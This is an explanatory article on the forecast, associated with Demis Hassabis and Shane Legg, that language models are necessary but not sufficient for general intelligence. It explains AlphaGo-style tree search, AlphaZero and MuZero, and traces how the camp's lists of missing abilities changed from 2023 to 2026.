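# The forecast that language models are necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence: the planning-and-search view

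## What is the planning-and-search view of language models?

The planning-and-search view is a forecast about how people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Its proponents expect large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to be one part of that machine. They also expect language models to need additions, chiefly the ability to plan and to search through possible courses of action.

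The view's best-known holder is Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran the laboratory, now Google DeepMind, until August 2026. He then became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company (ETV Bharat, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). In an early 2024 podcast interview with Patel, *Demis Hassabis*, he called large models "a necessary, but probably insufficient component of an AGI system". In January 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), that he was sure the final system would contain large models. He was unsure only whether they are "a key component or the only component", and he leaned towards thinking that AGI would take one or two more big innovations.

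Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, had described a similar combination in October 2023. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he told Patel that foundation models (large general-purpose networks, of which language models are the main kind) are very good predictors, and that truly creative problem solving also requires search.

Hassabis sets a higher standard for AGI than Legg does. Legg means a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people typically do. He would give the machine a very broad set of tasks, then have people look for an ordinary cognitive task at which it still fails, and accept it as an AGI if they can't find one. Hassabis, speaking to Kantrowitz, asked for everything human brains have ever managed, including devising a new theory of physics on the level of general relativity, and he added physical skill. A system could meet Legg's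 standard and fall far short of Hassabis's, so they could disagree about whether language models had proved sufficient even if they agreed on every fact about them.

The forecast is about what general intelligence requires and sets no date for it, so someone can think that something is missing and still expect researchers to find it soon. Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's October 2026 profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

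### The basic terms

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

In pretraining, the first phase of training, engineers adjust the network to raise this number for the text in an enormous collection. To write, the system draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats. Many language models now also learn from images, audio and video, which is why Hassabis often says "multimodal models".

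Unlike pretraining, which uses examples, reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise a score, called a reward, that its trainers set (Fortune, 2026). In Go, the reward comes from winning the game. For chatbots, it often comes from human evaluators, sometimes as just a thumbs up or thumbs down (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*).

Search means generating many possible continuations and evaluating them before choosing one. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves and devotes most of its computation to the promising branches. Any search needs a way to evaluate candidates, and a program, proof checker or model that tests whether a candidate answer is right is called a verifier.

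A world model predicts what will happen after an action. It may be written by hand, like the rules of chess in a computer program, or learned from data. Write $s$ for the present state of the world, $a$ for an action and $f$ for the model; then $f(s,a)$ is the predicted next state. Planning is choosing a sequence of actions by working out their consequences in advance, and with a world model the recipe is short. Starting from the present state $s_0$, apply the model again and again, and pick the sequence whose predicted end has the highest value $V$:

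$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_n} V(s_n),\qquad s_t=f(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

Planning of this kind usually involves search because there are many sequences to compare. A program can also search without planning. For example, it can generate a hundred answers to a maths problem and keep one that a verifier accepts, without predicting the effect of any action.

A reasoning model is a language model that has been further trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought, a text of intermediate steps, before it answers. Silver and Sutton (2025) pointed out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a language model can in principle carry out any algorithm this way, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Long chains of thought and tree search both use a lot of it.

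An agent scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that lets it act in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code. The software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A scaffold can also store notes and start other copies of the model. None of this has to change the network itself, whereas continual learning would. Continual learning means that a model learns from new experience after deployment and retains what it learns, without losing old skills.

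### Two claims in one forecast

Hassabis's phrase from 2024 combines two claims, either of which could be true while the other is false. The necessity claim is that an AGI will include a language model or a multimodal descendant of one. The insufficiency claim is that a language model alone will not be an AGI.

He has become more confident in the necessity claim than in the insufficiency claim. In 2024 he told Patel that a system could in theory learn everything from scratch by reinforcement learning, as AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero did with board games, but he thought it would be far quicker to start from what people have already written. His original necessity claim was therefore a prediction about the most plausible route to AGI, and a slower route without language models would not contradict it. By January 2026 he said he was sure of the necessity claim. He was still unsure of the insufficiency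 claim, and told Kantrowitz that it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough.

Legg gave a theoretical reason for pairing the claims. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general agent, starts from Solomonoff induction, a perfect method of prediction that no real computer can run. It then adds search and a reward signal, which turn the predictor into an agent. Legg concluded that anyone with a superb sequence predictor has solved much of the problem but has a further step to take. The analogy shows what prediction contributes and what search and reward add, but not how large the remaining step is for a real network that only approximates the ideal.

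Rivals of the view each reject one of its two claims. Supporters of the scaling view reject the claim that language models are not sufficient for general intelligence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has held a version of the scaling view since 2017 under the name "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that clever new methods matter little compared with a short list of quantities and conditions, among them raw computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that lets the model keep improving as these increase.

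Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the claim that language models are necessary for general intelligence. He regards them as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Hassabis explicitly told Kantrowitz that he disagrees with this view. LeCun and Hassabis can still sound alike. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, grouped them together against Amodei because both had said at the World Economic Forum that today's language models are not a path to human-level intelligence.

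LeCun and the planning-and-search camp think AI is missing the same thing, a system that predicts the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. They disagree about where the world model that makes these predictions will come from. Legg says foundation models are already world models "of a kind", and Hassabis wants to make them more reliable and add a planner on top. LeCun thinks current systems cannot build a world model, so an added planner would have none to use. His company, AMI Labs, hopes to learn world models from video.

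David Silver, who played a leading part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, worked at the same laboratory as Hassabis and Legg but gives learning from experience a much larger role than they do. He and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, wrote that imitating people has not produced superhuman intelligence across many important subjects and probably cannot. They propose an agent that learns from the results of its own actions over months or years. Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to pursue this at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. On Kahn's account, purists such as Silver think that a superintelligence will have to discard human knowledge and start from first principles, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are necessary. The Decoder noted that some Google DeepMind researchers, by contrast, still believe language models can go a long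 way.

### What "a language model alone" can mean

The insufficiency claim depends on what counts as an addition, and the phrase "a language model alone" has three possible meanings.

On the strictest definition, a language model is the pretrained network answering directly, one token after another, without training in deliberation. Legg was describing this in 2023 when he compared getting an answer from a foundation model to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, unreflective thought. Legg said such a model blurts out the first thing, and he wanted a System 2 that would use a world model to reason step by step about its options. Reasoning models were not yet available when he and Hassabis gave those first interviews.

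A second meaning includes the same network after reasoning training. It has learned to work through a problem before it answers, but it is still a single network producing tokens, with no separate planning program. Amodei uses the term this way. His list includes the objectives of both pretraining and reinforcement learning as things to scale, and he told Patel that it is a red herring to treat them as different in kind. Someone who thinks of reinforcement learning as DeepMind's contribution from the AlphaGo years may see the same reasoning model as a language model *plus* the missing ingredient, so the two could agree about everything the system does and still both claim to have been right.

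The third and loosest meaning is the network inside an agent scaffold. Every learned part of such a system is a language model and the rest is ordinary software, so one could argue that nothing important has been added. But the notes, tools and extra copies let the system do things that the network could not do in a single answer. Kantrowitz put a sceptic's version of this to Hassabis, saying that developers have piled tricks on top of language models, which can search the web but won't remember what they find.

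"Language models alone will not reach AGI" could therefore turn out true of the bare pretrained network and false of the scaffolded one.

### The narrow, middle and broad claims

The word "insufficient" is also vague, because it leaves open what is missing. Three readings are worth distinguishing. Here, a system satisfies a reading if it contains the ingredient that reading calls for, even if the system is far from general intelligence.

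The narrow claim is that AGI needs explicit search over a world model. Some part of the system has to generate alternative actions, predict the result of each and compare the results. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, meets this requirement within formal mathematics. A network proposes steps in a proof, a tree search explores sequences of steps, and a formal proof system computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step. The proof system is a hand-written world model of a very small, well-defined domain.

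The middle claim is that AGI needs trained deliberation at test time, in any form. Either tree search or a chain of thought with no tree and no separate model of the world would meet this requirement. R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an example of the second. In a passage that Silver and Sutton quoted, DeepSeek described its method as giving the model the right incentives and letting it develop ways of solving problems by itself.

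The broad claim is only that AGI needs something beyond pretraining. The first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, already met that requirement, because OpenAI had tuned the pretrained network with reinforcement learning from human ratings. Few people on any side would deny the broad claim, and Amodei could accept it without changing his position, since his list includes reinforcement learning.

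Each claim implies the next weaker one, but not the reverse. Evidence that pretraining needs a supplement, for example, is not evidence that the supplement has to be a tree search.

Hassabis's statements fall at several points on this scale. In 2024 he told Patel that large models would need an "additional planning search on top", which is close to the narrow claim, but in the same interview he also spoke of chaining lines of thought together, which a reasoning model does. The missing capabilities he listed for Kantrowitz in 2026 included better long-term planning, continual learning, better memory and more efficient use of the context window (the text a model can take in at once). The last three fall only under the broad claim, since they are neither search nor deliberation. A language model could lack them under any of the three meanings of "alone".

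## How does search make a learned model stronger?

Hassabis told Patel that large models would need "AlphaZero-like" planning on top. AlphaZero belongs to a family of game-playing programs that DeepMind built between 2015 and 2019, along with AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and MuZero. In each program, a neural network instantly estimates the best move, and a search looks ahead and often picks a different one. The planning-and-search camp begins its case with how much stronger this combination made the programs.

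### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A computer could in principle play a board game perfectly by examining every possible continuation. If a player has about $b$ legal moves at each turn and the game lasts $d$ turns, there are roughly $b^d$ continuations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts $b$ at about 35 and $d$ at about 80 for chess, and at about 250 and 150 for Go. That gives around $10^{123}$ continuations in chess and $10^{360}$ in Go, far too many to examine.

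AlphaGo uses two networks to shrink this tree. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible moves at each turn. The value network predicts who will win from a given position, so the search can stop after some moves instead of following every game to its end.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to imitate human players, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On games it had not seen, the network predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, in games against earlier versions of itself, and this copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. The value network learned to predict a game's winner from a board position. Its training data was 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against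 itself.

AlphaGo played better when its search used the network trained to imitate human moves than when it used the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people choose a varied range of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning had pushed the stronger network towards a single move. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to add search to a language model, since pretraining also trains a model to imitate many different people.

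The search builds a tree with the current position at its root. It runs thousands of simulations, each of which goes through four steps:

1. Select: starting from the root, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each position until it reaches the edge of the tree.
2. Expand: it adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network supplies a probability for each legal move from there.
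3. Evaluate: the value network estimates the outcome on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The 2016 program also played the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy and averaged the two results. AlphaGo Zero dropped these play-outs.
4. Back up: the program carries the result back along the path and updates the average value and the visit count of every move on it.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move from the root that it has visited most often.

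In the selection step, the score of a move $a$ in a position $s$ is

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation the search has obtained by playing $a$ from $s$, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. $P(s,a)$ is the prior, the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried this move, and $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from $s$. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the program favours exploration.

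The second part of the score is a bonus for moves that the policy network gives a high prior probability and the search has not yet tried much. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows slightly each time the search visits an alternative. Early in a search, the simulations therefore mostly follow the priors, and later they mostly follow the measured values.

### Move 37

An example shows how the rule can overturn the policy network's preference. Suppose only two moves matter. Move A has a prior of 0.6, and its value stays at 0.1 however often the search tries it. Move B has a prior of 0.01, and its value starts at 0 because the search has not tried it. Let $c=1$. The scores then change as follows.

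| Simulations so far | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 0.159 | 0.100 |
| 200 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| 203, after one visit to B | 0.142 | 0.571 |

For about 200 simulations, the search visits only A. Then B's bonus, which grows with $\sqrt{N}$, lifts B's score just above A's, and the search tries B for the first time. If the evaluation is 0.5, B's score jumps to 0.571 and the search switches to B. As long as B's average stays at 0.5, the search won't visit A again until the total has passed 18,000 simulations.

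The result here depends heavily on how long the program searches. With 200 simulations, it would never have tried B. With 400, it would have found that B was better but still played A, because A would have had slightly more visits. With 1,600, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move in training, B would have received about 87% of the visits.

Move 37, in the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, was a move like B. The chance that a human would have played it was 1 in 10,000, according to Gigaom's *AI Minute*. A program that just followed its policy network would never have chosen it. Legg told Patel that AlphaGo had identified the move as unlikely but plausible, and that the search had then shown it to be very good. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey inferred from the published algorithm that the move's value must have been very high to make up for such a low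 prior.

If B's prior were 1 in 10,000, all else equal, the search would need about a million simulations before it tried B. If A's value were also 0 instead of 0.1, it would need only about 6,000. The search therefore tries an unlikely move much sooner when the obvious moves look poor. This example illustrates the mechanism and does not reconstruct the game. The real AlphaGo also rescaled the policy network's probabilities and used its own setting for $c$.

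Search can miss a good move for the same reason. In the fourth game, Lee's move 78 led AlphaGo to play badly, and Lee won. According to a history of AlphaGo hosted by the technical publisher O'Reilly, Aja Huang of DeepMind later said that the team had fixed the weakness, and his explanation involved how the policy network guided the search.

### Training a network on its own search

The clearest measurement of what search adds comes from DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament that included two versions of the program with the same network. One played the move to which the network gave the highest probability, without searching. The other used the full search, with five seconds a move. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the network alone scored 3,055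 and the version with search scored 5,185. Taken literally, this gap means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000.

AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144 using search and 176 graphics processors. Two years later, the network that scored 3,055 nearly matched it without looking ahead. Search accounts for much of that strength too, because DeepMind had used it to train the network.

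AlphaGo Zero starts with random settings and no human games. It plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. For every position it keeps two things: the share of visits that each move received, written $\pi_a$, and the eventual result of the game, $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A single network produces both the move probabilities $p_a$ and the predicted value $v$, and training adjusts it to reduce

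$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's visit shares.

In the example above, the network gave B a probability of 0.01, but after 1,600 simulations the search had given it 87% of the visits. Training would therefore push B's probability up towards 0.87. The next search from a similar position would try B almost at once and could use its simulations to look further ahead. Google DeepMind (2017) said that AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher", because a better network makes the search stronger and the stronger search supplies better targets for the network.

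The rules of Go determine the score at the end of each game, so the loop doesn't simply reinforce the program's own estimates. If the network overrates a kind of position, the program will lose games from it, and training on the result, $z$, will lower the estimate.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54% of professional players' moves correctly, compared with 49% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was playing better than it within a day.

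AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules of each game. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training, and the finished version played Stockfish 100 times without losing. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong. Only the learning method was general, however, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

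Those four hours also took a lot of hardware, most of it used to play and search. DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised processors to generate the games and only 64, of a newer type, to train the networks on them.

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero both need the rules of the game to compute exactly which position follows each move during search. Outside board games and a few formal subjects, such rules are usually unavailable. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns a substitute. One part of its network turns the program's observations into a list of numbers that represents the current situation. A second part takes that list and a proposed action, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third part uses the list to predict move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. MuZero runs its tree search entirely over these lists.

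DeepMind trained the three parts together on sequences of real play. For each sequence, the network had to predict the rewards, the eventual outcome and the search's choices. It never had to predict what the board or screen would look like, so it could leave out details that didn't affect the decision. MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games and also learned Atari video games without being given their rules. Of the four programs, it's the closest to what the camp wants from language models, which would also have to plan with a learned and imperfect model. But MuZero could practise each game an enormous number of times, with a score to learn from.

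### Why the camp expects this to work for language models

In a post marking ten years since AlphaGo's match with Lee, Google DeepMind (2026) predicted that combining Gemini's world models, AlphaGo's search and planning techniques and specialised tools would be critical for AGI. Legg and Hassabis have given different reasons for expecting a similar combination.

Legg argued from theory, using Hutter's AIXI. Its predictor, Solomonoff induction, considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Write $\xi$ for the probabilities that result. At each step $k$ the agent chooses an action $a_k$ and then receives an input $x_k$, which includes a reward $r_k$. If $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $m$ is the last step the agent plans for, AIXI chooses

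$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{x_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(x_k\dots x_m\mid h,a_k\dots a_m)$$

Each sum averages over what might happen next, and each maximum picks the agent's best response. Written out in full, the formula is a tree like AlphaGo's, with the environment in place of the opponent. $\xi$ holds all of the agent's knowledge of the world, and the rest of the formula is the search and reward that Legg would add to a predictor.

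In his 2008 thesis, long before language models became useful, Legg suggested measuring a system's intelligence by how well it fills in missing words in a text. Patel pointed out that this is basically how developers now train language models, and Legg agreed that events had followed his thesis closely.

The formula needs a predictor that is right about the consequences of any action the agent might consider, including actions nobody has taken, but human writing mostly records what people did. A real predictor will also make mistakes, and the maximum in the formula makes them worse. It picks the branch with the highest predicted reward, which favours branches the predictor overrates. Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor, avoids most of these problems. AlphaGo Zero had exact rules for computing the next position and real game results to correct its values, but a language model planning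 a business negotiation would have neither.

Hassabis, arguing from experience with games, told Patel that "the better your world model is, the more efficient your search can be". A traditional chess program such as Deep Blue or Stockfish might look at millions of possible moves before each decision. AlphaZero looks at tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster at perhaps a few hundred. On this account, people need so little search because they have a much richer model of the game.

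Published measurements support the ratio in Hassabis's comparison of the two kinds of program, but his numbers are too low for match conditions. In chess, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. Their match allowed a minute for each move, so the totals per move would have been closer to 5 million and 4 billion. Hassabis's figure for grandmasters is an informal estimate.

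Searching fewer positions doesn't necessarily mean less computation. AlphaGo evaluated far fewer positions than Deep Blue, but Silver and colleagues noted in the AlphaGo paper that evaluating its networks took several orders of magnitude more computation than the simple formulas in traditional programs.

The trade-off also gives some support to the scaling view. If a better model needs less search, then developers who keep improving the model might eventually need very little. Hassabis himself said that human brains aren't built for Monte Carlo tree search, and that Einstein relied on extremely accurate mental models of physics with only a little search at the end. The trade-off doesn't set a minimum amount of search for general intelligence. The AlphaGo Zero result is better evidence for the planning-and-search view, since a network trained on millions of games played with search still gained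 more than 2,000 Elo points from searching during play. But in Go, one overlooked reply can lose the game, and foresight may matter less in other tasks.

### The obstacles outside games

Silver and colleagues described their method as most directly applicable to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says that the other problems suited to DeepMind's approach have an enormous space of possible solutions, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn a model of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. Protein folding qualified because researchers had already worked out about 150,000 structures and a protein tends to settle where its free energy is low.

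Every value in AlphaGo Zero's search tree ultimately depends on the final scores of Go games. Open-ended writing also has an enormous search space and plenty of data, but no rule determines whether an essay is insightful or a piece of advice is wise. Patel raised this problem with Hassabis, who agreed that the right reward is much harder to define in the real world but thought that scientific problems usually allow some way to specify the goal. This is easier still in mathematics when a proof checker can verify the result.

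For tasks with no clear test of success, such as writing an essay, a developer can train another model to judge the answers. But a search through many candidates will tend to find the ones that this judge overrates. In Go, playing on can reveal such an error, but an error in judging an essay may never be detected.

A language model also has many more possible moves than a Go program. AlphaGo Zero's network chooses among 362 options (the 361 points on the board, plus passing), while a language model typically chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000 or more. An answer of 1,000 tokens could then take $10^{5000}$ forms, against the $10^{360}$ continuations of a game of Go. The model's probabilities rule out nearly all of them, as the policy network does in Go, so the problem is smaller than the raw count implies.

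The policy's probabilities don't remove duplicates from the search. Different moves in Go usually lead to different positions, but a language model can express exactly the same thought in different sentences, so a search over tokens can use most of its computation comparing ways to phrase one idea. Developers could treat a whole step of an argument as a single move, but then the policy has no fixed list of moves to score. DeepSeek tried tree search while developing R1 but could not make it work well enough to keep.

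The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation that search needs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, even though its networks were tiny compared with today's language models. If a language model ran 1,600 simulations before each token, as AlphaGo Zero did before each move in training, and each simulation needed one run of the network, a 1,000-token answer would take 1.6 million runs. Ordinary generation takes 1,000.

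In early 2024, Patel asked Hassabis about the problem of cost. Hassabis expected computing to keep getting cheaper and researchers to find methods that learn more from the same data. He also argued that a more accurate model would need less search.

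## What did the camp say language models alone would lack?

In June 2023, while Google DeepMind was still training the first Gemini, Hassabis described it to Wired as "combining some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the language abilities of large models. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* says AlphaGo's reinforcement learning and tree search were meant to help Gemini solve problems and plan. But it also lists planning and memory among the future innovations that Google was designing Gemini to support, which left it unclear how much of AlphaGo the first version would contain.

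When Google announced Gemini 1.0 that December, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) instead emphasised in *Introducing Gemini* that the model had been trained from the start on images, audio and other material as well as text, rather than assembled from separately trained models. They didn't mention AlphaGo or tree search, and they mentioned reinforcement learning once, in the form already standard for chatbots, in which people rate the answers. They expected Gemini to improve planning in Google's chatbot, Bard, but left "advances in planning and memory" to future versions.

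Two details came closer to the promise. Gemini Ultra, the largest version, scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, using a method that let it reason more carefully about hard questions. Google had also used a specialised Gemini to build AlphaCode 2, a system for programming contests, and estimated that it did better than 85% of human entrants. However, AlphaCode 2 was a separate system that Gemini users could not turn on.

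Launch announcements leave a lot out, so the fact that this one doesn't mention search proves little. Hassabis's remarks to Patel a few months later are better evidence. He said the laboratory was working on planning mechanisms like AlphaZero's, and that using search to explore huge spaces of possibilities was "kind of missing from our current large models", which included the first Gemini.

### The first lists, 2023 and early 2024

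Legg's interview with Patel in October 2023 contains the camp's most detailed early list. His first example was understanding streaming video, but he said much more about episodic memory, the ability to remember a specific event after experiencing it once. People have a working memory for what has just happened, and their cortex absorbs general patterns over years. The hippocampus works on a timescale between these, quickly storing particular facts, such as a name heard today and remembered tomorrow. Legg compared a language model's context window to working memory, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to the connections in the cortex. He thought language models had no equivalent of the hippocampus.

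Developers were lengthening context windows to compensate, but Legg expected the real solution to be a change of architecture. Learning one fact quickly and learning deep patterns slowly are different optimisation problems, and he thought this was why the brain handles them separately.

Legg also thought language models would need search to be creative. The models of 2023 could blend things they had seen, for instance by retelling Harry Potter as a Kanye West rap, but he didn't expect any system to go truly beyond its training data without powerful search. His list of what the models lacked also included step-by-step reasoning and factual accuracy.

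Legg still saw "relatively clear paths forward" for most of the shortcomings and no "big blockers". He thought the missing abilities were research problems that a few years of work would probably solve. When Patel asked what the most likely cause would be if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029, Legg said he didn't know.

Hassabis's list from early 2024 overlaps with Legg's. He told Patel that, besides planning and search, models needed better personalisation and episodic memory, the ability to remember what a user had said a hundred conversations ago. He said they would have to become more factual before scientists could rely on them, and that they couldn't yet ask the right question, which he called the hardest part of science. Drawing on his neuroscience research, he added imagination, the ability to recombine parts of a world model into a new situation and use it to plan.

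In the same interview, Hassabis said that five or more years earlier he would have said AI might need another breakthrough before it could form concepts and abstractions. By 2024 he thought that large models clearly had some, and that they had learned a surprising amount about the world from text alone, though neat, explicit concepts might still require a further advance. Scaling had therefore supplied part of what he once suspected it couldn't, which is a reason to be cautious about his later lists of missing abilities.

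### The lists of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, Hassabis said models lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). Hierarchical planning means dividing a large goal into smaller ones and planning at each level. He also complained that models were very strong at some things and surprisingly weak at others, whereas an AGI should be robust at every cognitive task. He wanted a system that could invent its own scientific hypotheses, or a game as good as Go.

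Continual learning became prominent by the end of that year. In a forum post titled *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a listener to the company's podcast highlighted continual learning and world models from a December 2025 episode, and noted that Hassabis sometimes seemed to use "long-term memory" to mean continual learning. Legg also appeared on the podcast that month, and the published summary of his episode, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), describes current systems as superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in reasoning, continual learning and visual understanding.

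Hassabis explained several of the items when he spoke to Kantrowitz again in January 2026. He wanted a method of continual learning that "actually changes the model over time", rather than just putting a user's data in its context window, and said nobody had found one. He thought the most promising approach was to combine foundation models with the kind of learning that AlphaZero used, but warned that games are much easier than the real world. He also suggested that a system's memory should store only what is important, as the brain does.

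As an example of long-term planning, he said that people spend four years on a degree to get a better job ten years later. He said AI systems could plan only over short periods, and he thought they would need world models to do better. He saw an early version of these in video generators such as Google's Veo, because a model that can produce 10 or 20 seconds of realistic video must have learned something about how liquids and solid objects behave.

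Hassabis gave two long interviews in April 2026. The investor podcast 20VC published the first on 7 April, and its episode page, *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), includes a question about why AI can't learn continuously as people do. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he said AI still needs continual learning, long-term planning, better memory architectures and greater consistency. He called current systems "jagged intelligences" because they can do amazing things when asked one way but fail at something elementary when the wording changes slightly.

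The second interview, with the start-up investor Y Combinator, appeared on 29 April. Hassabis gave almost the same list, according to the automatic transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026): continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. He spent longer than in the first interview explaining why each one matters.

On memory, he agreed with his interviewer that developers were using "duct tape" when they put everything into the context window. A million tokens is enough for most documents but holds only about 20 minutes of live video if the system records everything. A vastly larger window wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the system would still have to find the information relevant to the decision at hand, which takes computation. He contrasted this with the brain, which replays important episodes during sleep and works them into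 what it already knows. DeepMind borrowed the idea in 2013 for a program that learned Atari games partly by replaying its own past experience.

He also blamed the lack of continual learning for the limits of AI agents. He said they were useful for parts of a task, but people couldn't yet leave them to complete a whole one because they didn't adapt to the setting they worked in.

Hassabis, once a chess prodigy, used chess as his example of inconsistency. He likes to play against Gemini and read its chain of thought. Sometimes the model considers a move, identifies it as a blunder, fails to find anything better and plays it anyway. AlphaZero's tree search would switch to another move once the blunder's score had fallen far enough. As a fix for Gemini, Hassabis suggested monitoring the chain of thought and intervening partway through, rather than tree search, and thought one or two tweaks might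 be enough. The model seemed to lack a kind of introspection, the ability to check its own thinking.

He was less sure what to conclude about creativity. He didn't think finding Move 37 was enough. He wanted a system that could come up with Go when asked for a beautiful game that people can learn in five minutes, play in an afternoon and need lifetimes to master. He thought today's systems couldn't do this, but allowed that a brilliantly creative person might get it out of them, in which case nothing would be missing from the systems themselves.

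The main statements compare as follows.

| Date | Speaker | Missing ability | Proposed remedy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Hassabis | Planning and problem-solving | AlphaGo's techniques inside Gemini | A plan for the next model |
| October 2023 | Legg | Episodic memory, creative search, step-by-step reasoning, factuality, video | Search; a new architecture for memory | No "big blockers" |
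| Early 2024 | Hassabis | Planning and search, episodic memory, factuality, imagination, asking new questions | AlphaZero-like planning on top of a better model | Large models "probably" not enough |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory, consistency, new hypotheses | – | AGI "a handful of years away" |
| December 2025 | Legg | Robust reasoning, continual learning, visual understanding | – | 50% for "minimal AGI" by 2028 |
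| January 2026 | Hassabis | Continual learning, memory, efficient context, long-term planning, high creativity | AlphaZero-style learning in foundation models; world models | Leans towards one or two breakthroughs |
| April 2026 | Hassabis | Continual learning, long-term reasoning and planning, memory, consistency, introspection | Monitoring chains of thought; perhaps one or two big ideas | "About 50-50" that a big idea is missing |

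### Which items left, stayed or were new

The biggest change concerns search, which both men treated as a missing ingredient in 2023 and 2024. Hassabis's lists of missing abilities from 2025 and 2026 include planning but not search. By April 2026 he was describing the chains of thought in leading models as aspects of AlphaGo's approach "coming back", according to StationLM. He hadn't given up on tree search, and said that Google DeepMind was looking again at its older ideas, including Monte Carlo methods. But he now presented tree search as one possible way to improve systems that already deliberate.

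Planning was on each of Hassabis's lists, as planning with search in 2024, hierarchical planning in 2025 and long-term planning in 2026. In January 2025 he listed reasoning as missing, without qualification, but by 2026 he was asking for *long-term* reasoning. The added qualifiers suggest that he thought models had acquired the short-term version of both abilities, which fits his remark to Kantrowitz that current systems can make short-term plans.

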